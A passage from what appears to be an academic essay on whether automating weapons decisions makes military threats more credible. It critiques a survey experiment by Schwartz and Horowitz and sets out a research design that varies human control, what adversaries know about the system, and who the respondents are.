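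The type of weapon matters even more. Shooting down an intruding aircraft is not normally suicidal, as a nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed country would be, so the defender's will is less in doubt and automation can add less credibility. With conventional human-machine teams, the main doubt is whether the defence will work, which the experiment did not test because it held Russia's military strength constant. The experiment also included no conventional threat for comparison, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to lack of space. They leave open whether automation would also make conventional threats more credible.

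Respondents were also told as fact that the system was on. Real adversaries would have to judge this for themselves, knowing that a government has a reason to lie. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no state is likely to share the source code that might prove its claim. They suggest that a public announcement, intelligence reports or a leader known to distrust the army could make the claim more plausible. If the public's 12.3-point rise shrank in proportion to its doubts, people who thought the claim 50% likely to be true would raise their estimate by about six points, and people who thought it 20% likely would raise theirs by about two and a half. The RAND players who changed autonomy settings to show resolve would have faced the same doubt in a real crisis.

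Finally, the researchers did not choose any respondents for being military officers. MPs are a good sample for studying a political decision to defend an ally, but their answers are poor evidence of whether a commander would sail past a line of unmanned boats, which depends partly on knowing what the boats can do. Zegart did survey officers, but the drones in that survey had human pilots.

### What a direct test would vary

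A direct test would describe a conventional threat, such as a warning that air defences and unmanned boats will fire on any force that enters a strait. Researchers would randomly vary who decides to fire: a person alone, a machine that needs a person's approval, a machine that a person can only stop, or a machine alone. They would separately vary whether the defender's own soldiers are in danger, to distinguish the effect of automating the decision from the effect of keeping soldiers off the battlefield.

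The scenario should also vary what the adversary knows. Some respondents would read that intelligence agencies have confirmed the autonomy setting, some that the defender only claims it, and others would read nothing about it. The scenario could also describe how the defender's crews behaved in exercises, such as whether they left the machines on throughout or often switched them off. That detail would test whether a force's distrust of its own machines weakens its threats once an adversary learns of it.

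Respondents should estimate the chance of being fired on if they enter the strait and the chance if they stay out, and then decide whether to enter. Those three answers would measure credibility, reassurance and effectiveness separately. Officers and officials from countries that might face such a threat would be the most useful respondents, but they are also the hardest to recruit. If each person read only one scenario, researchers would need about 480 respondents for each level of human control to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a nine-point difference in the decision to enter. They could use fewer if each officer judged several scenarios, as in Lushenko's conjoint experiment.
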